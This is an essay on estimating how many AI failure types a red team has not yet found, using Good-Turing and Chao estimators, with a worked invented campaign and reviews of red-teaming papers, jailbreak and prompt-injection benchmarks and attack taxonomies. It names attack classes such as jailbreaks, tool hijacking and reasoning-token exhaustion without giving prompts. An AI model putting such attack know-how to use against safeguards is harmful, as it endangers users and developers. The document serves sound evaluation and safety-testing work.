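# Estimating the failure types a red team has not found: Good-Turing and Chao-type corrections in small samples

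## What a count of failure types leaves out

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. The red team may be a handful of specialists typing prompts, or a program that writes and sends thousands of them. Its report often summarizes the results as a count, such as "we found 40 distinct failure types". A reader can conclude that at least 40 types exist, but cannot tell from the count whether the team missed none, one or hundreds.

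Statisticians have worked on this since the 1940s. They call it the unseen species problem, after the naturalist who has caught 40 species of butterfly and wonders how many more there are. Two of their estimates appear in almost every treatment of it: the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next catch is a new species, and Anne Chao's estimate of how many species remain uncaught. Both use the number of species caught only once, the number caught only twice, and so on, which can't be recovered from the total number of species.

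### The terms, with an invented campaign

A hypothetical red team tries 5,000 times to make a chat assistant fail. Each try counts as an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. An attempt counts as a failure once someone confirms that its outcome was bad, and this team confirms 200 failures.

Red-teaming papers usually call the ratio of the two, here 4%, the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a human or model judge deems successful, and they warn that the judge is often a poor stand-in for the criteria people care about. The rate does not measure the number of failure types, since it is 4% whether one trick works 200 times or 200 tricks work once each.

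A failure type is a class of failures that the report counts as one, and it corresponds to a species in the estimators. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction between a "failure case", a single input that the model gets wrong, and a "failure mode", a recurring pattern of cases with a common cause. Their modes have to recur, though, and their clustering step sets isolated cases aside as noise. A failure type can consist of a single failure, and the corrections for unseen types depend heavily on those isolated cases.

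The invented team sorts its 200 failures into 40 types:

| Times the type was seen | Number of types | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 10, 14, 18, 25, 30 and 42 | 6 (one each) | 139 |
| Total | 40 | 200 |

The middle column gives the frequency counts, where f1 is the number of types seen exactly once, f2 the number seen exactly twice, and so on. Here f1 = 18, f2 = 8, f3 = 5 and f4 = 3. A type seen once is called a singleton, and a type seen twice is called a doubleton. Six common types account for 139 of the 200 failures, while nearly half the types on the list were seen only once.

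The total of 40 is the observed count. The reader wants the richness, which is the total number of types, seen and unseen, that the testing process could ever produce. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, write richness as the observed count plus f0, the number of types seen zero times, so an estimate of either one gives the other. Richness depends on the testing process as much as on the system under test. If the invented team only ever sends single messages in English, a failure that needs a long conversation in Turkish is an unreachable type for that team. More testing of the same kind will not find it, and no correction computed from the team's own record can count it.

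The missing mass is the probability that the next failure is of a type not yet seen, and sample coverage is one minus the missing mass. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is much smaller, because most attempts don't produce a failure. If 4% of attempts succeed, that chance is 0.04 times the missing mass.

### Why the count falls short

A red team's count of failure types cannot exceed the number that exist unless its judge mistakenly splits one type into two. Estimating how many types the team missed requires probability theory.

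Suppose that each failure belongs to type i with probability pᵢ, that these probabilities add up to one, and that the n failures are independent of each other. One failure misses type i with probability 1 − pᵢ. All n failures miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the type turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding over all the types gives

expected observed count = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] = richness − Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

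The sum on the far right is the expected number of unseen types, and it appears in that form in Good (1953), *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*. With two or more types, every term is a positive number raised to a power. The sum shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so the expected count of observed types is below the richness after any finite amount of testing.

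A small example has three failure types, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two failures are of the same type with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the expected number of types seen after two failures is 1 × 0.46 + 2 × 0.54 = 1.54. The formula gives the same result, 3 − (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.9²) = 3 − 1.46 = 1.54. The expected count rises to 2.23 after five failures, 2.62 after ten and 2.88 after twenty, by which point nearly all of the shortfall from 3 comes from the chance that C has not yet appeared.

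If the three types had been equally common, five failures would have shown 2.60 of them on average instead of 2.23. The count therefore depends on the effort and on how evenly the failures spread over the types, and a reader who sees only the count cannot separate either effect from the total number of types. Evenness has a large effect at the scale of the invented campaign. If the system had exactly 40 types, all equally common, 200 failures would leave an average of a quarter of one type unseen, and a count of 40 would be nearly complete. But a type that accounts for one failure in a thousand has an 82% chance of not appearing in 200 failures. The 18 singletons suggest that at least part of the team's list is closer to the second case.

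The small case also shows how coverage differs from the share of types found. Suppose five failures include types A and B but not C. The missing mass is then 0.1 and the sample coverage is 0.9, although the team has found only two of the three types. This follows Good's definition of coverage, the proportion of the population that belongs to the species in the sample. The two measures are easy to confuse, and Schmitz and Rahmann in one passage describe coverage as the proportion of species observed, which here would be two thirds.

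The weakest assumption behind these estimates is that attempts are independent. An attacker who finds a failure tends to keep trying similar attacks, so the number of failure types not yet found can be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

Catches from a moth trap show how the number of species found depends on sampling effort. From 1933 to 1936 the entomologist C. B. Williams ran a light trap in one spot at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in Hertfordshire, England. Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), in *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, give the catch for samples of several sizes. An eighth of the 1933 catch contained on average 440 moths of about 90 species. An average full year brought in 3,902 moths of 176 species, and the four years together 15,609 moths of 240 species. Naturalists had recorded 461 species of these families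 in the county, though some may never have come to a light in that field.

Some of that growth came from changes in conditions from year to year. Williams estimated that 15,609 moths caught in a single year would have included only about 226 species, about 14 fewer than the same number caught over several years. If a red team tests for months while the developer updates the model, some of the new failure types it finds could likewise come from changes in the model.

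### Where the corrections come from

The 1943 paper began with butterflies that Alexander Steven Corbet had collected in Malaya. Of the 620 species, 118 were singletons, 74 doubletons and 44 had turned up three times. Corbet stopped collecting a common species once he had 24 specimens of it, which cut off the upper end of the record but left intact the low counts, which matter most here.

The statistician Ronald Fisher, who analysed the figures, pointed out that a collection alone cannot show how many species are absent from it. He therefore assumed a shape for the way abundance varies between species. Under that assumption, the expected numbers of species seen once, twice, three times and so on follow the series f1, f1·x/2, f1·x²/3, with x slightly below one. For Corbet's butterflies, the series predicted 135, 67 and 45, against the observed 118, 74 and 44. It also implies that doubling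 an already large catch adds a fixed number of new species, about 30 for the Rothamsted moths. By extrapolation, Williams estimated that trapping every species on the county list would take nearly a thousand years.

Another line of work started in wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. I. J. Good, Alan Turing's main statistical assistant there in 1941, recalled in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979) that Turing had used an urn model to work out how common a species really is from how often it appears in a sample. Good published the result in 1953 with Turing's permission and gave him most of the credit. The method doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of abundances, which was the great advance on Fisher. Good suggested applying it to literary vocabulary, accident proneness and chess openings as well as to animals. He was open about its limits and mostly did not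 try to estimate the number of unseen species.

In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) tried to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works total 884,647 words, 31,534 of them different. Of these different words, 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. Efron and Thisted concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more. Their calculation assumes that any new text would resemble the known works, and they noted that this would not hold for a newly discovered bundle of business letters.

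Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyzes arbitrary facts using the missing mass, which here means the chance that a new example is absent from the training sample. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much more information a model would reveal if someone kept querying it.

### Three questions that come apart

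A reader of the report of 40 failure types may want to know how likely the next failure is to be of a new type, how many types are left to find, or how much harm the unfound types would do. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Shakespeare's vocabulary shows that the missing mass can be small even when many types are unseen. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next word of a similar text would be new is the number of words used once divided by the total number of words, or 14,376 in 884,647, about 1.6%. By Efron and Thisted's bound, however, Shakespeare had left more words unused than he had used. Both can be true because each unseen word is very rare. The same applies to failures. A missing mass of 8% could be eight unseen types at 1% each or eighty at 0.1% each, and the repair work would be very different.

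Frequency counts record how often each failure type came up but not how severe it was, and a type that nobody has seen has no severity score. Rarity in testing also doesn't imply rarity in use, because the probabilities pᵢ describe what this red team's attempts bring up, while the harm done after release depends on what users and real attackers try. A type that accounts for one in a thousand of the team's failures might occur every day for some group of customers, or might never occur again.

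Answering the first question can help a team a good deal in deciding whether to test for another week. Planning repairs requires an answer to the second. The decision to release the system depends mostly on the third, which a species estimate cannot answer by itself, even when the team has computed it well.

### What an automated red-teaming paper reports

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes attack prompts, mutates the promising ones and scores the responses. The system found 47 "validated vulnerabilities" in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On the same query budget, three human experts found 12, random prompts 5, attack templates 18 and an earlier automated method, AdvPrompter, 23.

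The paper is more careful than many about raw totals. It warns that a method can score well on discovery count by finding many variants of the same jailbreak, and it reports six metrics:

- discovery rate: unique validated vulnerabilities per unit of time
- coverage score: how many of six preset threat categories the attacks set off
- severity distribution
- false positive rate, from an expert audit of a sample
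- reproducibility rate: whether a finding can be triggered again in independent trials
- novelty score: distance from the starting prompts and from published attack patterns

All six measures describe what the system found, including the coverage score, which counts a whole category as covered after a single strong enough hit. This score is unrelated to sample coverage in Good's sense. In the paper's experiments, the system found 47 vulnerabilities with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000, and 52 with no limit. The coverage score was six out of six each time, so it could not rise as the system found more vulnerabilities. It does show how the findings are spread over the categories, which the total does not. When Wei and colleagues dropped the requirement to spread attacks over the categories, the system still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two of the six categories.

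The paper also plots discoveries over a 20-hour run. The rival methods level off early, while the paper's own system is still finding new vulnerabilities late in the run, which the paper presents as a strength. That is reasonable as a comparison of search methods, but the rising curve also means that the count of ways GPT-OSS-20B can fail was still incomplete when the run stopped. Readers can't estimate how incomplete it was, because the paper does not report how many of the 47 vulnerabilities were found once and how many were found twice.

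## Sorting failures into types and counting them

The number of types seen once (f1) and the number seen twice (f2) depend on which failures the team treats as the same. The team decides this before it applies any formula, and in a campaign of 200 failures these decisions can change the estimated total by twenty types or more. Even if Wei and colleagues had published f1 and f2 for their 47 vulnerabilities, a reader would need to know what they counted as one vulnerability.

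### What makes two failures the same

The number of failure types depends on how a judge sorts the failures, as three examples from the invented campaign show. One tester asks the chat assistant for a story, and a character in it gives away another customer's address. Another tester's story gets the assistant to produce malicious code. A plain request with its letters reversed gets the address again. A judge who sorts by method of attack counts two types, stories and reversed letters. A judge who sorts by harm also counts two, leaked addresses and malicious code, but groups the failures differently. Sorting by both method and harm gives three types. The failures could have one, two or three causes, and the transcripts alone aren't enough to determine how many.

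Software security mostly sorts flaws by cause. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out when a flaw in a software product gets its own public ID number. Flaws should get separate numbers if developers can fix them independently. If a buffer overflow happens only when an integer overflow does, the two count as one flaw. Products that share vulnerable code share one number. When assigners can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable, they should assign a single number. They may merge or split numbers later.

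This test only partly applies to AI systems. A developer who patches a line of code can check which crashes stop. Retraining a model changes its behaviour on many prompts at once, so a team may not learn whether two failures could be fixed separately until long after writing its report. The test works better for failures in the software around the model, such as a tool with too many permissions. For other failures, a team will usually have to sort by method, harm or both, and the choice should depend on who will use the count. People building filters against attacks need to know about methods, and people deciding whether to release the system need to know about harms.

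The same findings can give very different counts. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found 271 defects in Firefox, but the security advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 CVE entries. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* explains that three of those entries bundle many memory errors together, so neither count is wrong.

### Fixed lists and open lists

A team can list its types before testing starts or add a type whenever a failure fits none of the existing ones. A fixed list is easier for judges to apply consistently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is a standard test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. Its taxonomy groups attacks by mechanism, with rules meant to put the same attack in the same category every time. Version 1.0 tests at least one attack type in each of eight categories but does not claim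 to cover every type within them.

With a fixed list of failure types, richness cannot exceed the length of the list. A team can find failures in every category while failures that fit none of them go uncounted. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, all six threat categories already contained failures at the smallest budget.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) lists 507 attack types, drawn mainly from 932 papers about attacks on language models. It sorts them into a matrix with four rows for the attacker's goals (getting past safety training, hijacking tools, extracting information and disrupting the service) and six columns for the defences an attack can get around. The paper also places three large public benchmarks in the matrix, and together they cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, covers four cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo,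 which hide instructions in the data that an AI agent reads, both cover the same two others. Three further benchmarks added no new cells.

A red team could therefore find every failure that these benchmarks can produce without testing anything in the row for service disruption. Part of that gap exists because all six benchmarks score only the content of the answer. One published attack makes a model use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while its answers stay correct. A team that scores only content will not count this attack as a failure however often testers try it, so for that team it is an unreachable type.

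The 25% also depends on the unit. The benchmarks cover about 80% when weighted by leaves instead of cells, because they reach the cells researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the number of leaves in a cell reflects research attention, not danger. That is a fair reason, but weighting every cell equally is also a choice, and they describe the rows and columns themselves as design choices.

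None of the 507 types covers extracting information through instructions hidden in outside data, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for it. A list can also include each property of an attack but miss combinations of those properties. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that benchmarks of prompt injection, the kind of attack InjecAgent and AgentDojo use, together cover most individual properties but leave many combinations untested. It also reports that a benchmark with more test cases isn't necessarily broader.

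An estimate computed from a fixed list therefore applies only to that list. To learn about failures beyond it, a team needs to let judges create new types for whatever doesn't fit. A single "other" category is a poor substitute because it hides many types under one name. Sixty of the 507 leaves work as catch-alls of this sort, each with ten or more distinct techniques, and the largest has 126.

### How fine the types are

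Narrower definitions produce more types, usually more singletons, and so larger estimates. They also make judges disagree more. Iyer and colleagues had two experts sort 115 attacks independently, and they compared two AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200:

| Level | Number of classes | Experts agree | Models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (matrix row) | 4 | not reported | 94.5% |
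| Matrix cell | 24 | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| Leaf | 507 | 70.4% | 63.0% |

In 29 of the experts' 34 disagreements about leaves, one expert accepted the leaf the software chose and the other wanted a more specific one on the same branch. They seem to have disagreed mostly about how finely to sort the attacks, and much less about what the attacks were.

A sorting mistake is also more likely to raise f1, the number of singletons, when the types are fine-grained. If a judge sorts 200 failures into 507 leaves, most leaves stay empty, so a misplaced failure will often land in an empty one and become a singleton. With 24 cells, it will more often land among other failures and leave f1 unchanged.

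Software testers face this problem with fuzzers, programs that feed large numbers of generated inputs to software until it crashes. Many different inputs can trigger the same bug, as *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) points out, so testers group the crashes automatically, often by the chain of function calls active at the time. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes a scheme with two levels. The coarse level compares only function names and tends to lump dissimilar crashes together, while the fine level also compares line numbers. Automatic sorting can both count one bug as several and merge distinct bugs on the same software, as described in *FirmReBugger* (2026), a framework for testing firmware fuzzers.

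### Failures, sessions or testers

The estimates assume that failures are independent, which is rarely true within one session. A team can reduce the problem by counting each type once per session, or once per tester, instead of counting every failure.

The unit of counting changes the frequency counts. Suppose that for three of the eight doubletons in the invented campaign, both occurrences came from the same session. Counting by session turns those three into singletons, so f1 rises from 18 to 21 and f2 falls from 8 to 5. With everything else unchanged, Chao's estimate of the total would rise from about 60 to about 84. A red team's report has to name its unit because the meaning of "seen once" depends on it.

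### What sorting errors do to the estimates

Estimates of unseen types depend heavily on how failures are sorted, unlike the attack success rate. These estimates rely on the number of singletons, which are types seen only once. When a judge wrongly splits a failure off from a common type, that failure becomes a singleton.

The Good-Turing missing mass is f1 divided by the number of failures, and Chao's estimate adds f1²/(2·f2) to the observed count of types. The invented record gives a missing mass of 18/200 = 9% and a Chao total of 40 + 18²/16, or about 60. If six of the 18 singletons are misclassified cases of common types, correcting them lowers the observed count to 34 and f1 to 12. The missing mass is then 6%, and Chao's total is 34 + 12²/16 = 43. The six errors had raised Chao's total by about 17 types, six from the observed count and about 11 from the f1² term.

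Wrong merging pushes the estimates the other way. The judge may have absorbed rare types into common ones, or taken two singletons for one doubleton. Each row of the table shows what the team would have calculated if it had sorted correctly:

| Judge's mistake | Observed count | f1 | f2 | Missing mass | Chao's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 18 | 8 | 9% | 60 |
| Split six failures off common types | 34 | 12 | 8 | 6% | 43 |
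| Absorbed six singletons into common types | 46 | 24 | 8 | 12% | 82 |
| Merged two pairs of singletons | 42 | 22 | 6 | 11% | 82 |

Wrongly merging two pairs of singletons into doubletons distorts Chao's estimate of the total number of types as much as six wrong mergers among the common types, because merging singletons lowers f1 (the number of types seen once) and raises f2 (the number seen twice).

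A judge who is right 97% of the time makes six mistakes in 200. When experts checked 200 of Gemini's classifications for Iyer and colleagues, they found 16 mistakes, 12 of which put an attack on the right branch but in the wrong leaf. Mistakes inflate the estimates most when they are scattered and inconsistent. If a judge makes the same wrong split twice, the result is a false doubleton instead of a singleton, and Chao's total falls slightly, from 60 to 59.

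### Findings that do not come back

A team can also make mistakes before sorting, by counting reports that nobody has confirmed. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models repeat their own findings. The models looked for security flaws in code, which is different from attacking a chat assistant but raises the same counting problem.

The study used ten small JavaScript applications with 44 known findings from Snyk Code, a conventional scanner that gives the same output every time. Five configurations of Claude models, all since superseded, reviewed each application five times with the same prompt, for 250 runs in total. With each configuration counted separately, the models matched 158 reference findings, and 134 of these (85%) appeared in all five runs. The models also made 161 distinct reports that matched nothing in the reference set. Of these,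 80 appeared in only one of the five runs, 24 in two, 23 in three, 12 in four and 22 in all five. Unmatched reports varied widely by configuration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run, while Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five, all of which appeared in more than one run.

Of the 161 unmatched reports, 80 appeared in one run and 24 in two, which suggests that many more remain unseen. The version of Chao's estimate for repeated runs would add about 107. If most of the reports that appeared in only one run are false alarms, most of those 107 would be false alarms too.

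The contrast between matched and unmatched findings is weaker evidence than it looks. The study comes from Snyk, whose product Snyk Code competes with reviews by AI models, and the scanner's own output served as the answer key. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that using this key to test accuracy would be circular, and they plan a later version with an independent key (Snyk, 2026).

The two groups of findings also had different sorting rules. A report counted as a match if it named the right kind of flaw, regardless of where in the application it placed the flaw. Two unmatched reports counted as the same only if they gave the same file and line number. A model that placed the same flaw on line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next would have produced two singletons, so the finer rule by itself makes the unmatched reports look less repeatable.

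A team also can't tell from repetition alone whether a finding is true. In one application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a way of smuggling commands into a database, in a function that only prints its input and never reaches a database. In another, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that the scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real.

### A correction from microbiology

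Microbiologists have a similar problem on a larger scale. They identify microbes by reading DNA, and a reading error can produce a sequence that matches nothing else in the sample and passes for a species seen once. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, proposed discarding the observed number of singletons and estimating it from the types seen two, three and four times:

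estimated f1 = 2·f2²/(3·f3) + 2·f2 · [f2/(3·f3) − f3/(4·f4)]

The first part is a lower bound on the expected number of singletons. It follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which also yields Chao's bound on the number of unseen types from f1 and f2. The second part uses Good-Turing reasoning to estimate how far the singleton bound falls short. The analyst then puts the new f1 into the usual formulas and reduces the observed count to match.

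In one sample of viruses from pig faeces, this lowered the singletons from 8,025 to 2,831 and the estimated richness from 62,057 to 10,261. The true richness is unknown, and two other methods estimated it at 1,990 and 846,113.

Chiu and Chao also simulated communities of 2,000 species, with samples of 2,000 to 10,000 individuals. Without errors, the number of singletons eventually fell as the samples grew. When 10% of individuals were wrongly counted as new species, the number kept rising. A red team can check for this pattern by plotting its number of singletons against its number of failures. A steady rise can be a sign of such errors, but in a short campaign it may only mean that many types are still unseen.

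The correction worked well in large samples, but its estimates were too low in small samples with very uneven abundances, like the invented campaign. With f2 = 8, f3 = 5 and f4 = 3, the formula gives 10.4 singletons instead of 18, and Chao's total becomes 39, one fewer than the team's own list. If one type seen three times had turned up a fourth time, the formula would give 17.3 singletons and a total of 58. If one type seen four times had turned up only three times, it would give 2.2 singletons and a total of about 25. A correction that changes this much with one sighting is no use for 200 failures. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* found that the estimate can fall below zero with sparse data, and adapted the correction.

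It also assumes that f2, f3 and f4 are reliable. This assumption fits random reading errors better than the errors of a model judge, which can repeat the same mistake, as the Claude models did with the function that only prints its input.

Deleting the singletons doesn't solve the problem either. Common software for processing DNA sequences does this by default, and Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, argue that Chao's estimate is then meaningless. If the invented team deleted its 18 singletons, it would have 22 types left, and the estimates of the missing mass and the number of unseen types would both be zero. ProbeLLM's clustering step, which sets isolated cases aside as noise, would have the same effect. Deng and colleagues also doubt that unreliable singletons should be kept, and suggest using coarser types for this kind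 of estimate.

A red team with 18 singletons can check whether each is genuine or an artefact by reading all 18 transcripts and sending the prompts again. In microbiome data, it is almost impossible to make this distinction for an individual singleton, according to *Richness estimation in microbiome data obtained from denoising pipelines*.

### A procedure for sorting

For a campaign of a few hundred failures, checking by hand is more reliable than a statistical correction:

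1. Confirm each failure before sorting it. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of flaws that its AI had found in Firefox, but only 22 led to CVE entries, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The rest were crashes and logic errors without security consequences. Checking is slow, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* complains that plausible but wrong reports cost far more to answer than to produce. Replays should stay out of the frequency counts, or every confirmed singleton becomes a doubleton. Because models vary from run to run, one unsuccessful replay doesn't disprove a failure.

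2. Write down the sorting rule, then sort blind. The judge should see the failures in random order, without the tester's name, the tester's own label or the current tally of types. If the rule changes halfway through, the judge has to sort everything again from the start, so the team should keep every transcript.

3. Have two judges sort a sample independently. The sample should include every singleton and doubleton and a random draw from the common types, because a check of the singletons alone can't reveal rare types that a judge has absorbed into common ones. Publish the agreement from before the judges compare notes. Iyer and colleagues' experts went from 86.1% to 89.6% on matrix cells after discussion. Two copies of the same model make a poor pair, since they are likely to share mistakes.

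4. Recompute the estimates with the doubtful singletons counted both ways, and at two levels of fineness. With six doubtful singletons, the invented team would give its total as 43 to 60. Suppose that broader definitions reduce its 40 types to 22, with six singletons and three doubletons. Chao's total is then 28 and the missing mass 3%, from the same 200 failures that gave 60 and 9%. Each figure needs its definition of a type printed beside it.

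## Estimating the chance that the next failure is of a new type

The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, f1/n, is 18/200, or 9%, for the invented campaign. A red team can compute it without knowing how many types exist or how common each one is.

If one of the 200 failures had arrived last, it would have shown a new type only if none of the other 199 shared its type, that is, only if it is a singleton. Repeating this check for every failure gives 18 that would have been new and 182 that would not. Ohannessian and Dahleh define the estimator this way in *Distribution-Dependent Performance of the Good-Turing Estimator for the Missing Mass*.

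### From singletons to missing mass

Let pᵢ again be the probability that a failure belongs to type i. After n failures, type i adds pᵢ to the missing mass if it has not turned up yet, which has probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding over all the types gives

expected missing mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Type i is a singleton if one of the n failures shows it and the other n − 1 do not. Any of the n failures could be the one, so the probability is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding over the types gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

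expected value of f1/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only in the exponent. The second is the expected missing mass after n − 1 failures instead of n, which matches the exercise of taking one failure out. Since the missing mass can only shrink as failures come in, f1/n is slightly too high on average. The difference between the sums is

bias = Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This bias is never more than 1/n. The quantity n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ is a probability, so pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ is at most 1/n. The bias is the average of the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ terms, weighted by pᵢ, so it has the same bound. With 200 failures, it is at most half a percentage point.

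In the earlier example with three types, of probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected missing mass after five failures is 0.116, while f1/n averages 0.153. On average, the estimate is too high by 0.037, well below the bias limit of 1/5.

Doubletons can remove most of this bias. The expected number of doubletons is n(n − 1)/2 times Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻², which is almost the same sum as the bias, so 2·f2/(n(n − 1)) is a good estimate of how much to subtract. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, proposed a refinement that has nearly this effect. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2013), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, state it for sample coverage. Written for the missing mass, it is

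missing mass ≈ (f1/n) · (n − 1)·f1 / [(n − 1)·f1 + 2·f2]

For the invented campaign, the second factor is 3,582/3,598, which lowers the estimate from 9.00% to 8.96%. A team may as well use the refinement, since it takes little extra work, but it makes no practical difference at this sample size.

The derivation assumes that failures are independent draws and that the probabilities pᵢ stay fixed. Attackers who follow up their own successes break these assumptions, which is also a problem for every interval below.

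### Per failure or per attempt

The 9% is the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type. The estimated chance that the next attempt produces a new type of failure is 18/5,000, or 0.36%. This comes from the same formula, with "nothing went wrong" counted as one more type, seen 4,800 times. The number of singletons stays at 18, and n becomes 5,000. Multiplying the 9% by the 4% attack success rate also gives 0.36%.

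The two figures differ by a factor of 25. About one failure in eleven would still be of a new type, but a reader who sees "the chance of a new type is 0.36%" without the unit may conclude that testing is nearly complete.

A team can also lower the per-attempt figure without learning anything. If the hypothetical team had sent another 45,000 harmless prompts that could not cause a failure, the chance per attempt would be 0.036%, but the chance per failure would still be 9%. The per-failure figure therefore better describes how complete the list is.

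The per-attempt figure is more useful for planning, because a team budgets for attempts. The missing mass stays the same until a new type turns up, so the average wait for the next one is one divided by the chance per attempt, here about 280 attempts. Finding ten new types would take more than ten times as many attempts on average, because the chance falls with each discovery.

### How far off the 9% could be

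A second, equally skilled team testing the same system in the same way might have recorded 12 singletons or 25, so an estimate of the missing mass needs an interval that accounts for this variation.

The usual one comes from Esty (1983), in *A Normal Limit Law for a Nonparametric Estimator of the Coverage*, where the statistician Warren Esty proved that the error of the Good-Turing estimate follows a bell curve in large samples. The documentation for a function in a Python library for biologists, scikit-bio's *skbio.diversity.alpha.esty_ci*, gives the 95% interval as

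f1/n ± 1.96·√W, where W = [f1·(n − f1) + 2·n·f2] / n³

For the invented campaign, W = (18 × 182 + 2 × 200 × 8)/200³ = 0.00081. Its square root is 0.028, and the interval is 9% plus or minus 5.6 points, or about 3% to 15%. The same formula with n = 5,000 gives 0.13% to 0.59% per attempt, so the average wait for the next new type could plausibly be from 170 to 760 attempts.

The margin of error must be wider than the plus or minus 4.0 points that 18 out of 200 would have as an ordinary proportion. An ordinary proportion estimates a fixed quantity, but the missing mass depends on which types happen to turn up. If a type with a probability of 1% turns up for the first time, the missing mass drops by a whole point. The formula includes the number of doubletons, f2, because it helps to estimate how large these drops are. In the invented record, the doubletons account for about half of W.

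Chao and Jost reprint beetle counts from two sites at Osa in Costa Rica. Collectors caught 237 beetles of 112 species at an old-growth site, with 84 singletons, and 976 beetles of 140 species at a second-growth site, with 70 singletons. Although the second-growth site has the longer species list, the estimated chance that the next beetle is a new species (the missing mass) is only 7% there, with the interval running from 5% to 9%, compared with 35% at the old-growth site, where the interval runs from 28% to 43%.

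Esty's interval relies on a large sample, and the theorem does not guarantee that 200 failures are enough. The interval clearly fails for much smaller samples. Suppose that a pilot test produces 20 failures, with five singletons, three doubletons and two types that occur more often. The estimate is 25% and the interval runs from −6% to 56%. The negative probability is a sign that the bell curve no longer fits. Chao and colleagues write that sample coverage can be estimated very accurately as long as the sample is "reasonably large", a condition that 20 failures do not meet.

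A different kind of interval holds for every sample size and for every set of probabilities pᵢ. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved limits on how far the missing mass can stray from its own average. The appendix of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* combines them with two other facts: the bias is at most 1/n, and replacing one failure can change f1/n by at most 2/n. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

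1/n + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true missing mass. For 95% confidence γ is 0.05, and with n = 200 the formula gives 0.363, or plus or minus 36 points. Here is how the methods compare for the same record:

| Method | What it assumes besides independence | Range for the missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proportion | The missing mass is a fixed quantity (false) | 5% to 13% |
| Esty's interval | A large sample | 3% to 15% |
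| Distribution-free bound | Nothing | 0% to 45% |

The last range is too wide to be of much use, and a team would need about 10,300 failures to narrow it to plus or minus five percentage points. It doesn't mean that 45% is likely, because the bound has to cover every possible set of probabilities, including ones that would almost never produce the invented team's record, and each inequality in the proof loosens the bound further.

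Results on the average error give a better idea of how much of that width is unnecessary. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth over many hypothetical repetitions of a campaign. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for the Good-Turing estimate it is close to the expected value of Esty's W, and that in the worst case over all sets of probabilities it lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for large n. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, proved that the lower figure is correct. With 200 failures, the square root of 0.608/200 is 0.055, so the typical error is at most about 5.5 points. Doubling that gives a rough 95% range of plus or minus 11 points, far narrower than 36.

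The worst case arises when there are about 1.17n types, all equally common. For 200 failures, that means about 235 types, and a team would expect about 86 singletons. The invented team has only 18, and six types account for most of its failures, so its situation is evidently milder. Esty's formula gives it a typical error of 2.8 points. Skorski also covers cases where the number of types has a known limit, as with a fixed list. For 24 categories and 200 failures, the worst typical error drops to about 2.2 points, but this applies only to the categories on the list.

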